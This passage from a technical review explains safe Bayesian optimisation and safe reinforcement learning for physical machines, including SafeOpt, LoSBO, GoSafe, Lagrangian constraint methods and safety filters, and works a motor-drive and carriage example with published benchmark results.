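The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, the patterns it chose began to outperform the physicians' best choice. The study had only one patient and no control group. The method also assumes that the patient's response does not change over time, but ten weeks of gripping exercises could have improved the grip by themselves.

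### Particle accelerators

The European XFEL is a particle accelerator that produces extremely short X-ray flashes. Lasers distribute a timing signal along 3.4 km of the machine, and the controllers for the lasers and their links need careful tuning. In *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System* (2023), Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues tested their method on a simulation of this system and a small laboratory version, but not on the accelerator itself.

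Like StageOpt, the method expands first and optimises afterwards. During expansion, it uses a short length scale, so the model's predictions for untried settings stay uncertain. It then freezes the safe set and fits a new length scale to the data, which lets the model make predictions about more distant settings. Because the safe set is frozen, a wrong prediction can no longer add an unsafe setting to it.

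The simulation had ten gains. To keep the calculations manageable, each method searched along one line through the space at a time. From ten different starting points, the new method needed 296 trials to find the optimum and SafeOpt needed 671. When both searched two-dimensional planes instead of lines, the new method needed 1,365 trials and SafeOpt needed 2,284.

The laboratory system had one laser and one link. The team compared their method with Nelder–Mead, a classical search method that does not model the machine. With one-second measurements, noise sometimes made Nelder–Mead settle on poor gains. With ten-second measurements, it did as well as the new method but took about 400 seconds instead of 80. Nelder–Mead therefore used about 40 trials and the new method about 80, so the new method was faster because it could tolerate shorter, noisier measurements, even though it needed more of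 them. The published results cover speed and timing error but do not include a count of violations, so they show that the method is fast on real equipment but are weak evidence that it is safe there.

The idea of searching along lines comes from *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutny and colleagues, 2019). They tuned a real accelerator, the Swiss Free Electron Laser. One operating limit there is a minimum pulse energy, which matters when other scientists are using the beam. The safe version of their search stayed within its safety constraint.

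Some constraints on an isotope-separation line return only "safe" or "unsafe". SafeOpt's guarantee does not apply to these constraints, because the result jumps from one value to the other at the boundary. Ramos Garces, De Boi and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how far each setting was from the limit, and gave the search those estimates along with the real labels (*Efficient tuning of an isotope separation online system through safe bayesian optimization*, 2024).

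In the motor drive without an ammeter, a simulation might predict 58 A at gain 6 and 79 A at gain 8. The search could then estimate how quickly current rises with gain, which it could not do from "safe" labels alone. But if the simulation predicted only 65 A at gain 8, the same approach could classify a gain as safe when it actually trips the cutout.

The team tested the method on a computational model of the isotope line planned for MYRRHA, a Belgian research reactor. The method broke the constraints significantly less often than two versions of safe Bayesian optimisation that learned from the labels alone. The team also varied the accuracy of the simulation to find out how accurate it must be for the method to be worthwhile.

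## Safe settings that are never reached, and guarantees that fail

A search that uses tried settings to certify untried ones must assume how fast the constrained quantity can change. Given the motor drive's true slope of 10 A per unit of gain, SafeOpt could certify all seven feasible gains after one trial at gain 3. But an engineer who has to guess the slope may guess too high or too low.

Suppose the guess is 20 A per unit. The trial at gain 3 returns 30 A, so gain 5 can draw at most 30 + 20 × 2 = 70 A and joins the safe set. A trial at gain 5 returns 50 A, which adds gain 6 to the safe set. A trial at gain 6 returns 60 A, so the bound for gain 7 is 80 A and the search can go no further. The lowest cost it finds is 5, although gain 7 has a cost of 2.

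If the guess is 5 A per unit, the bound for gain 10 is only 30 + 5 × 7 = 65 A. After the first trial, the search then certifies every gain in the range as safe, including the three that trip the cutout.

| Assumed slope, A per unit | Certified after the first trial | Certified in the end | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | Three certified gains fail |
| 10 (correct) | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 | All feasible gains, no failures |
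| 20 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 6 | Misses the best gain |
| 40 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 | Misses gains 5 to 7 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 | Never leaves the starting gain |

One number therefore determines both how much of the space the search can reach and whether its trials are safe. The logged slopes of 10 A per unit between gains 3 and 6 suggest that 20 A is too high, but they do not prove it, because the slope may change at higher gains.

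Smaller steps reduce the loss. If the engineer can set the gain in steps of 0.01 and the ammeter is exact, a search that uses the overestimate of 20 A per unit roughly halves its distance to the limit with each trial. It reaches gain 6.99, with a cost of 2.02, on the tenth trial, so the overestimate adds trials but hardly reduces coverage.

### A bound that users cannot supply

SafeOpt also needs a *confidence factor*, which is the half-width of its ranges in standard deviations. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what it takes to calculate the factor correctly. The tightest formula they give is

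β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

Here R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, K is the matrix of covariances among the tried settings, I is the identity matrix, and δ is the permitted probability of an error. B is an upper bound on the norm of the true function, which measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel.

An engineer can learn about R by testing the sensor, but B is harder to learn about because the norm depends on the whole function, including the parts that nobody has measured. Suppose the kernel gives every setting a standard deviation of 1 before any trial. A function consisting of one bump with the kernel's own shape and a height of 3 has a norm of 3. Adding a second such bump of height 4 far away raises the norm to √(3² + 4²) = 5, while adding it in almost the same place as the first raises the norm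 to almost 7.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive an upper bound on it from ordinary engineering knowledge in realistic cases. Calculations from the function's values at a limited number of settings give only lower bounds on the norm.

The formula adds B to a positive term, so a function with a norm of 10 needs a factor above 10. Published implementations of SafeOpt and its variants instead use a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, and Fiedler and colleagues know of none that calculates the factor. An engineer can't find a suitable constant by trial and error, because only failures reveal that a factor is too small, and SafeOpt is meant for machines on which even one failure is unacceptable.

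### Violations with a fixed factor

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the ranges themselves on 100 random functions of one parameter, each with a norm of 10. They drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements from each function. With a factor of 2, the function left its range at one or more settings in 27% of the sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, which suggests that the ranges almost always failed for some functions and almost never for others.

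They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. The goal was to maximise the function while keeping its value above a threshold. In the table, a score of 0% means the final setting is at the threshold, and 100% means it is the best one. The last row is LoSBO, their own method.

| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final score |
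|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Calculated factor, norm bound too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Calculated factor, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Calculated factor, norm bound too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The calculated factors allowed a 1% probability of error. With a norm bound of 2.5, the violation rate averaged across functions stayed below 1%, but on the worst function 13% of runs broke the limit. The average can therefore understate the risk for an engineer, who has only one machine.

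Using the correct norm prevented every violation, but almost a third of the runs could not start exploring. Doubling the bound as a precaution stopped two thirds of the runs from starting. After one trial, the model's standard deviation at the tried setting is still about 0.1, so multiplying it by a factor above 10 gives a range of more than 1 on either side. In the main tests, each measurement was within 0.01 of the true value, so this range is at least 100 times the largest possible measurement error.

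These rates come from artificial functions with a threshold close to their average value, so unsafe settings were common. A smoother machine with more room below its limit would probably have fewer violations. But hardware campaigns without violations are also weak evidence of a low rate. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a drone with a factor of 2 and had no violations in 30 trials, but even if 4% of campaigns had a violation, a single campaign would have none 96% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 campaigns without a violation.

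Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it, is cautious but does not guarantee safety. Stenger and colleagues also call the result cautious in their 2026 review, which lists newer work on the problem, including a derivation of the factor by Molodchyk and colleagues (2025) and a method by Tokmak and colleagues (2025) for estimating the norm. Stenger and colleagues still consider the derived factors often too conservative, and these factors still require the right kernel. An estimate of the norm has to come from the trials so far, so it could miss a steep region that the search has not reached.

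### A wrong length scale

The confidence factor multiplies the model's standard deviation, so a wrong kernel can cause violations even when the factor is right. The earlier motor-drive examples used a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring gains. With a length scale four times as long, gains four units apart have that correlation. After one trial at gain 3, the upper end of the range at gain 8 is then 65 A. SafeOpt's simpler rule, which uses no Lipschitz constant, would certify gain 8 as safe, although the motor draws 80 A there.

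Fiedler and colleagues tested the same error in SafeOpt with a calculated factor. They report that when the model's length scale was four times too long, violations occurred in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of runs on the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above the permitted 1%. A length scale five times too short led to worse final settings. A different type of kernel with the correct length scale made almost no difference.

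Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) used SafeOpt on a full-size autonomous race car. After each lap, it adjusted a single number that set how much acceleration the car's planner could demand in the next lap. The search had to keep wheel slip, distance from the planned line, and the difference between the front and rear slip angles within limits. According to Stenger and colleagues, the team reported safety violations caused by wrong parameters in the Gaussian process. A violation meant exceeding one of the limits, not necessarily crashing.

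Many safe searches now fix the kernel's parameters before the campaign instead of fitting them to the data during it. This prevents a few early trials from producing an overconfident model. However, the review notes that it is not always clear how to choose the parameters for a machine whose behaviour is unknown.

### Taking the model out of the safety check

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, certifies settings without using the Gaussian process. In the motor drive, a gain x′ joins the safe set if a trial at some gain x returned a current y for which

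y + E + L × |x′ − x| ≤ 70 A,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant. The true current at x is at most y + E, and it can rise by at most L per unit of gain on the way to x′, so the current at x′ is within the limit. If L and E are correct and the starting settings are safe, every trial is safe with certainty.

The surrogate model still determines which certified gain to try next. An engineer can therefore change the model's length scale or confidence factor during the campaign without affecting safety. In the tests, LoSBO used a confidence factor of 2 and had the highest average score and no violations.

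But Fiedler and colleagues gave LoSBO correct assumptions in these tests. They calculated the Lipschitz constant L from the true function and added 10%, and they set E to twice the largest error. They tried wrong kernels and length scales, which LoSBO's safety check does not use, but not a wrong L or E. The absence of violations therefore does not show that engineers can supply these numbers for a real machine. The table at the start of this section shows what LoSBO would do in the motor drive with an exact ammeter and a wrong slope.

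The search cannot safely estimate L from its own trials. Suppose a resonance raises the current at gain 7 to 85 A. The slopes measured between gains 1 and 6 are all still 10 A per unit, so a search that relied on them would certify gain 7 and trip the cutout. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, rule out estimating L during the campaign because the trials needed for the estimate would also have to be safe. They suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave engineers to judge the assumptions case by case.

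Even a correct constant can reduce coverage, because it has to be large enough for the steepest part of the range. If the current rose by 20 A per unit of gain only above gain 8, the correct constant would be 20, and the search would stop at gain 6 as before.

The noise bound can fail as well. If the ammeter briefly drops out and reads 0 A at gain 6, with E = 1 A and L = 10 A, the upper bound for gain 10 is 0 + 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 A. That one reading certifies every gain up to 10, and those gains stay certified because the safe set never shrinks. If the noise follows a bell curve, no finite bound always holds. With E set to three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 50 readings is too low by more than E is about 6.5%, though not every such error would certify an unsafe setting.

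SafeOpt has a proof that it eventually finds the best reachable setting, but LoSBO does not. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw none in their tests. Menn and colleagues (2024) have since applied LoSBO to a controller that keeps a car on its path.

### Why local expansion cannot cross a gap

Now suppose the resonance is at gain 5, where the drive draws 80 A, and the other gains draw their usual currents. Gain 5 is infeasible, while gains 1 to 4 and gains 6 and 7 are feasible. The steepest rise in current is from 40 A at gain 4 to 80 A at gain 5, so the correct Lipschitz constant is 40 A per unit of gain. Starting from gain 3, the search certifies gains 1 to 4 and stops. The lowest cost it finds is 17, compared with 2 at gain 7.

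No other slope would help. With any slope small enough to certify gain 6 from gain 4, the rule would also certify gain 5, which is unsafe. This is because the bound at gain 6 must be 70 A or less, and the bound at gain 5 is lower because gain 5 is closer to gain 4. The same argument applies with more parameters, because a straight line between two separate safe regions always passes through an unsafe setting.

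Without a Lipschitz constant, the model's uncertainty usually grows with distance from the tested settings, so the upper end of its predicted range exceeds the limit before the far side of the gap. This is why SafeOpt stayed in its first region in the chessboard test by Marco and colleagues. Fiedler and colleagues always started their main tests in the region that contained the best setting, so their scores do not include the loss from failing to reach a better region.

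### Switching to a safe controller during the trial

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps by using sensor readings taken during a trial, whereas SafeOpt waits for the result. Many machines take time to fail, so GoSafe can start a trial at an uncertified setting and monitor the machine's *state*, such as its positions and speeds. If the state gets close to the edge of the region from which a known safe controller can recover, the program switches to that controller.

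In the motor drive, suppose that switching back to gain 3 immediately stops the current from rising, and that the current can rise by at most 5 A between two readings. The program switches back whenever a reading exceeds 65 A, so a trial at gain 5 ends before the cutout trips. A trial at gain 6 peaks at 60 A and runs to the end, so gain 6 joins the safe set and the search has crossed the gap.

A trial at gain 7 would reach 70 A, so the program always interrupts it. Baumann and colleagues proved that GoSafe finds the best safe setting, to a chosen accuracy and with high probability, if a trial at that setting never reaches the edge of the recoverable region that the search can learn. The drive doesn't meet this condition, so the best gain GoSafe can find is 6. The proof also needs the bound on the norm, but the experiments used a fixed factor of 3.

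The search has three stages. It first runs SafeOpt from the machine's usual starting state. It then starts trials from other states to learn which ones the known controllers can recover from. It tries uncertified settings only in the third stage, and if it finds a new safe region, it repeats the stages there, beginning with the first. Without the second stage, few states would be known to be recoverable, so the program would interrupt many trials unnecessarily.

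Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that is hinged to the end of a rotating arm and falls unless a controller keeps balancing it. They tuned two controller gains. The first stage took 20 trials and the second took 100. The program interrupted most trials in the third stage, but the search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole did not fall in any run.

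Constrained expected improvement, which allows failures, found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed more than a hundred extra trials. Safety is not the only reason for the difference, because constrained expected improvement also used a length scale ten times as long to explore faster. If each failure had a 10% chance of destroying the pendulum, constrained expected improvement would have had a 65% chance of destroying it in the first run and a 52% chance in the second.

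### Reusing the states of earlier trials

GoSafe's second stage needs a grid over the machine's states. For a robot arm with seven joints, ten values per joint angle give 10 million combinations, before counting speeds. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by reusing the states from successful trials. If a trial at setting A passed through a state and stayed safe until the end, switching to A in that state should lead to the same safe continuation. Each successful trial therefore provides a backup controller for every state it visited.

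This requires the measured state to include everything that affects what happens next. If the program does not measure the motor's temperature, a backup that worked when the motor was cold may fail when it is hot. The program must also measure the state often enough, and there must be a known limit on how far the state can move between measurements.

The constraint must apply to each moment separately, as a minimum distance from an obstacle does. A limit on total energy would not work, because a new setting might use 60% of the allowance before the switch and the backup another 50% after it, even though either setting alone would have stayed within the limit for a full trial.

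GoSafeOpt found better controllers than SafeOpt and its high-dimensional variants in simulation and on a real seven-joint arm. The hardware test had three runs of 50 trials, with no violations. The team believed that the safe settings in this task formed one connected region, so although the test shows that distant trials can speed up a search, it doesn't show that the method crossed a gap between safe regions on the arm. Widmer, Kang and Sukhija extended the approach to learn across gaits in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, and safely tuned a four-legged robot's controller for several of them in simulation and on hardware.

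### What an interrupted trial still shows

In the drive with a resonance, the trials at gains 5 and 7 left similar records. In both, the current exceeded 65 A and the program switched to gain 3. But gain 5 would have tripped the cutout, while gain 7 is the best feasible gain. An interruption shows only that the program could no longer guarantee safety, so the interrupted setting may still be safe.

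The full peak current is at least the highest reading recorded before the switch. If the cost can only grow, the full cost is at least the running total at that point. Measurements taken after the switch describe gain 3 and should not count towards the setting under test.

The pendulum test did not use such bounds. For each interrupted trial, the program gave the model a score of 0 and a safety margin of 0. Under the scoring formula, any trial that stays within the limits scores at least 0.5, so the 0 acts as a fixed penalty. The short length scale probably kept this penalty from affecting many other settings. GoSafeOpt adds measurements to the model only if a trial runs to the end. For an interrupted trial, it stores the setting and the state at the switch.

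GoSafe uses the stored state to decide whether to repeat an interrupted trial. When the known recoverable region grows, the program checks whether it would still interrupt each trial at the same point, and makes the setting available again if not. For example, if a faster ammeter let the program wait until 69 A before switching, a previously interrupted trial at gain 6.8 could now finish. Whether a setting has a full result therefore depends partly on when the search tried it.

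### More parameters

With more parameters, each trial certifies a smaller share of the space as safe. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1, and a trial in the middle certifies every setting within 0.2 of it. That is 40% of the space with one parameter, 13% with two, 0.03% with six, and about one part in 4 million with ten.

The calculations also become harder with more parameters, because SafeOpt needs a list of settings, usually a grid. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 settings and five give 10 billion. Kirschner and colleagues avoided this by searching along lines. Another variant replaces the grid with a swarm of candidate settings, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that that variant's safety guarantee is only heuristic.

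Their own solution, LoS-GP-UCB, doesn't need a grid. Each trial under LoSBO's rule certifies a ball of settings around the tried one as safe, and a standard optimisation program can search each ball separately for the most promising setting. With one parameter, the method did only slightly worse than LoSBO. On functions with two, six and ten parameters, with 100 trials per run, they compared it only with random search.

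This removes the need for a grid but does not prevent the loss of coverage. In the example with ten parameters, 100 balls would cover less than 0.003% of the space even if none overlapped. A search can still find a good setting by moving steadily in one direction, but it will provide very little information about the other feasible settings.

### Machines that change

SafeOpt and LoSBO never remove a setting from the safe set, and this is justified only if the machine doesn't change. Suppose wear raises the current from 10 A to 11 A per unit of gain. Gain 7 then draws 77 A and trips the cutout, although it was safe in an earlier trial. If the current reached 24 A per unit, even the trusted starting gain would draw 72 A.

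One remedy is to trust measurements less as they age. If wear can raise the current at any gain by at most 0.5 A per trial, a measurement that is n trials old needs an extra margin of 0.5 × n. A reading of 30 A at gain 3 then certifies that gain for 80 trials, while a reading of 60 A at gain 6 certifies gain 6 for only 20. Settings near the limit, which are often the best ones, therefore lose their certification first, and the search has to use some of its trials to retest them.

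Stenger and colleagues describe two main approaches in the literature. One builds an assumed rate of change into the Gaussian process, as in the example. König and colleagues (2021) combined this with safe search in a simulation of a rotating drive whose damping changed steadily. The assumed rate has the same weakness as an assumed slope, because underestimating it allows unsafe trials and overestimating it makes certified settings expire too soon.

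The other approach deletes old data, either continuously or when the program detects a change. Holzapfel and colleagues (2024) combined change detection with ideas from safe search to tune the position controller of a real quadcopter. Waiting for a change before deleting data avoids unnecessary repeat trials while the machine is stable. But if the program deletes all its data, the safe set shrinks back to the starting settings, and the search has to certify everything else again.

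## Constraining a learning agent while it explores

SafeOpt keeps one setting fixed for a whole trial. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* makes choices throughout the trial, often many times a second. At each step it reads the machine's *state*, such as its position and speed, and picks an *action*, such as a motor current. The machine moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a score for that step. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to the end, and corresponds to a trial. Between episodes, the agent adjusts its policy to maximize the total reward.

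An engineer can't classify actions as safe or unsafe without considering the state in which they are taken. Suppose a motor moves a carriage along a track with an end stop. Full current is harmless when the carriage is standing still in the middle of the track, but it causes a crash when the carriage is already moving fast near the end.

A learning agent's policy is usually a neural network with tens of thousands or even millions of parameters, whereas tuning a controller usually involves fewer than ten. Certifying such a large space region by region is impractical. Most methods limit the average harm the policy does, or restrict which states and actions the agent may try. In these methods, coverage refers to states rather than settings.

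### A limit on average harm

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which gives each step a safety cost as well as a reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple version. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where r is the reward at each step, c is the safety cost, T is the number of steps in an episode, and E is the average over episodes. In their tests, the safety cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, an episode has 1,000 steps, and the limit d is 25.

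A limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode does little to constrain any single episode. A policy can meet a limit of 25 by having no unsafe steps in 24 episodes and 625 in the next. A much lower limit also restricts how many episodes can be unsafe. If the average is at most 0.05 unsafe steps, no more than 5% of episodes can contain one. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to limit the probability of an unsafe episode, but learning tended to stall when they used that probability directly, so they limited an average instead.

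### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to enforce the limit is to put a price λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, on each unsafe step. The method repeats three steps:

1. Run some episodes with the current policy and measure the average reward and safety cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the safety cost.
3. Add η × (average safety cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

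The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is under it.

In an invented example, the carriage's policy has only one adjustable number, its boldness b, between 0 and 10. The average reward is 20b − b², and the average number of unsafe steps is 5b. Without a limit, the best boldness is 10, with a reward of 100 and 50 unsafe steps. With a limit of 25 unsafe steps, the best boldness is 5, with a reward of 75. With a penalty of λ for each unsafe step, the best boldness is 10 − 2.5λ, so the correct penalty is 2. The table shows the first five rounds for two step sizes, assuming the agent immediately finds the best policy for each penalty.

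| Round | Price, η = 0.02 | Unsafe steps | Price, η = 0.14 | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 43.8 | 3.50 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 39.1 | 0.88 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 35.5 | 2.84 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 32.9 | 1.37 | 32.9 |

With the small step size, the policy approaches the limit from above, so every round exceeds it. With the large one, the penalty overshoots and the policy alternates between too risky and too cautious. Over 20 rounds it averages 25.7 unsafe steps, close to the limit, although half of the rounds exceed it. A real agent reacts more slowly because it changes its policy only slightly in each round and estimates the averages from noisy episodes.

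The penalty for unsafe steps rises only after such steps have happened, so an agent that meets the limit by the end of training may still have violated it along the way. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that all earlier performance bounds for methods that adjust a penalty in this way let extra caution in one round cancel a violation in another. Those bounds therefore guarantee safety only for a final mixture of policies, not during learning. They proved a bound without this cancellation for a new algorithm, which can still violate the limit, but its total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

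Much recent work tries to reduce the swings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the multiplier update to an integral controller, which reacts to accumulated error, and describes versions that also react to the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances, but its tests were all in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. The problem worsens when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. In the simulated benchmarks of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the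 limit.

### Limiting every update

An early alternative was to keep each new policy close to the limit instead of waiting for a price to settle. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a method, CPO, that chooses each update to increase the estimated reward while keeping the estimated safety cost within the limit. Both estimates come from episodes run with the old policy, so CPO also limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones. The paper proves that the new policy's expected safety cost is at most

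d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the permitted change in the policy and γ is a discount that gives later steps less weight. The term ε is the largest change in expected future safety cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the next action.

This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

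Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that ignore the safety cost. The table gives averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO scores 1.

| Method | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Rate of unsafe steps in training |
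|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods were almost within the limit by the end of training, but over the course of training they still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO. They lost two thirds or more of the reward, and on the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned no reward on average. CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. They ran each method only three times per task and tuned the algorithms by hand, so the exact ranking matters less than these large gaps.

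The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. Even an agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would have had 250,000 unsafe steps, which would be unacceptable on real hardware. Ray and colleagues add that agents without a model or a memory of past data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. *Safety Gymnasium* later extended this kind of benchmark to camera input and multiple agents, with a library of 16 algorithms.

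Mestres and colleagues use a newer update that approaches the limit from the safe side. Let V be the average safety cost minus the limit, and g the direction in which V rises fastest. Among all changes ξ to the policy's parameters, the method picks the one closest to the steepest increase in reward that satisfies

αV + g·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive numbers that the engineer chooses. The less room is left below the limit, the smaller the permitted move towards it. In the carriage example, start at a boldness of 3, set α and β to 1, and take half of each calculated change. The average number of unsafe steps goes from 15 to 19.3, 21.9 and 23.3, and never passes 25.

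That calculation uses exact averages, while a real agent has to estimate them. The paper's safety bound therefore requires a minimum number of episodes per update. For a policy with 65,000 adjustable numbers, gradient terms no larger than 1, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 0.1% chance of error, that minimum is about 250 million episodes. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this requirement. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also warns that sampling and approximation errors can push expected cost over its limit, and that such a limit does not guarantee that any single run is safe.

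### Exploring only where the agent can return

An agent can lose the ability to keep exploring without being damaged. For example, a rover may drive safely into a crater but be unable to climb out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines a policy as δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can return to its starting state with a probability of at least δ.

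This probability includes the agent's uncertainty about the terrain, so the method needs a prior belief about where each action might lead. Suppose a valley has two paths out, one of which ends in a fatal drop, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the safe one. A way home certainly exists, but any plan the agent makes has only a 50% chance of finding it, so entering the valley is 50% safe under this definition.

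Moldovan and Abbeel proved that finding out whether δ-safe policies exist is computationally intractable in general. Their algorithm instead uses a lower bound on the chance of return, which makes it more cautious than necessary. In one small example, it overestimated the chance of getting stuck by a factor of two.

The algorithm was tested on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of 45° but climb only 5°. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the reduction in the height model's entropy.

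| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover required to have a 70% chance of return learned eleven times as much, though few teams would accept a 30% risk of losing a real rover. When the required chance was 100%, safe exploration was impossible. The method avoids any place from which return seems too uncertain, even if a good route back exists.

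Ray and colleagues object that requiring returnability also excludes useful but irreversible actions, such as a robot drilling a hole.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines returnability with the expansion of a safe set. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if it can certify the state as safe and can both reach it and return from it through certified states. SafeMDP needs the same prior knowledge as SafeOpt, including safe starting states, and also exact knowledge of where each action leads. In the Mars example, "north" is known to move the rover one square north, but the steepness of the ground is unknown.

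On a simulated area of 120 m by 70 m, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. A version that did not require a safe way back soon got stuck. A version that always measured the most uncertain safe place had no failures but covered only a small part of the area, because it did not choose measurements to expand the safe set.

SafeMDP avoided the crater and also some safe ground around it that it lacked the data to certify. The study excluded more ground by adding a safety margin, setting the slope limit at 25° although it assumed that the rover could climb 30°. As in published versions of SafeOpt, the confidence ranges were narrower than the proof requires.

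### Planning for bad outcomes

When the effects of its actions are unknown, the agent can learn a model of them from past episodes and plan for worse outcomes than the model predicts. Suppose the carriage is 10 cm from the end stop. The model predicts that after one more step at full current, the carriage would need 7 cm to stop, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The step looks safe if the agent plans for the mean, but an agent that allows for two standard deviations plans for 11 cm and rejects the step.

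If gentler runs narrow the prediction to 7 ± 1 cm, the planned distance falls to 9 cm and the agent can use full current. If the agent learns nothing about full current from those runs, the uncertainty remains and it never tries full current. Pessimism therefore keeps the agent from visiting states it can reach only through actions it cannot learn about from gentler ones.

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports results from a simulated grid. The agents started with a prior belief about the outcomes of their actions and rejected actions whose estimated risk was above a limit. With a strict limit, they never tested some actions that might have been optimal. But the cautious agents explored more of the grid per episode than an ordinary learner, because they mostly avoided situations that would have trapped them. At the same risk limit, agents with one prior behaved much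 less safely than agents with another.

A model that starts with little data offers little protection. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a physical model car learned to drive around an obstacle using a planner that penalised uncertain predictions. Switches on its front recorded each collision. At first the car could not avoid the obstacle or the side walls. After ten rounds of training, it finished almost 70% of its runs without a collision.

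*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in safety guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning. For model-based learning, it lists guarantees that come from additional tools, including safety filters.

### Filters and backup policies

In reinforcement learning, a safe controller like GoSafe's is called a *backup policy*. For the carriage, it could be full braking. A *safety filter* checks each action before it reaches the motor. It allows the action if the backup policy could still prevent a crash afterward, and otherwise substitutes a safer one.

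Suppose the carriage is moving at 1 m/s, 11.5 cm from the end stop, and full braking slows it at 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from a speed v, which is 10 cm at its current speed. The agent proposes to accelerate at 5 m/s² for the next 10 milliseconds. That would leave about 10.5 cm of track, but the carriage would then need 11.0 cm to stop. The filter therefore reduces the acceleration to 2.4 m/s², about the most that still leaves enough room to stop.

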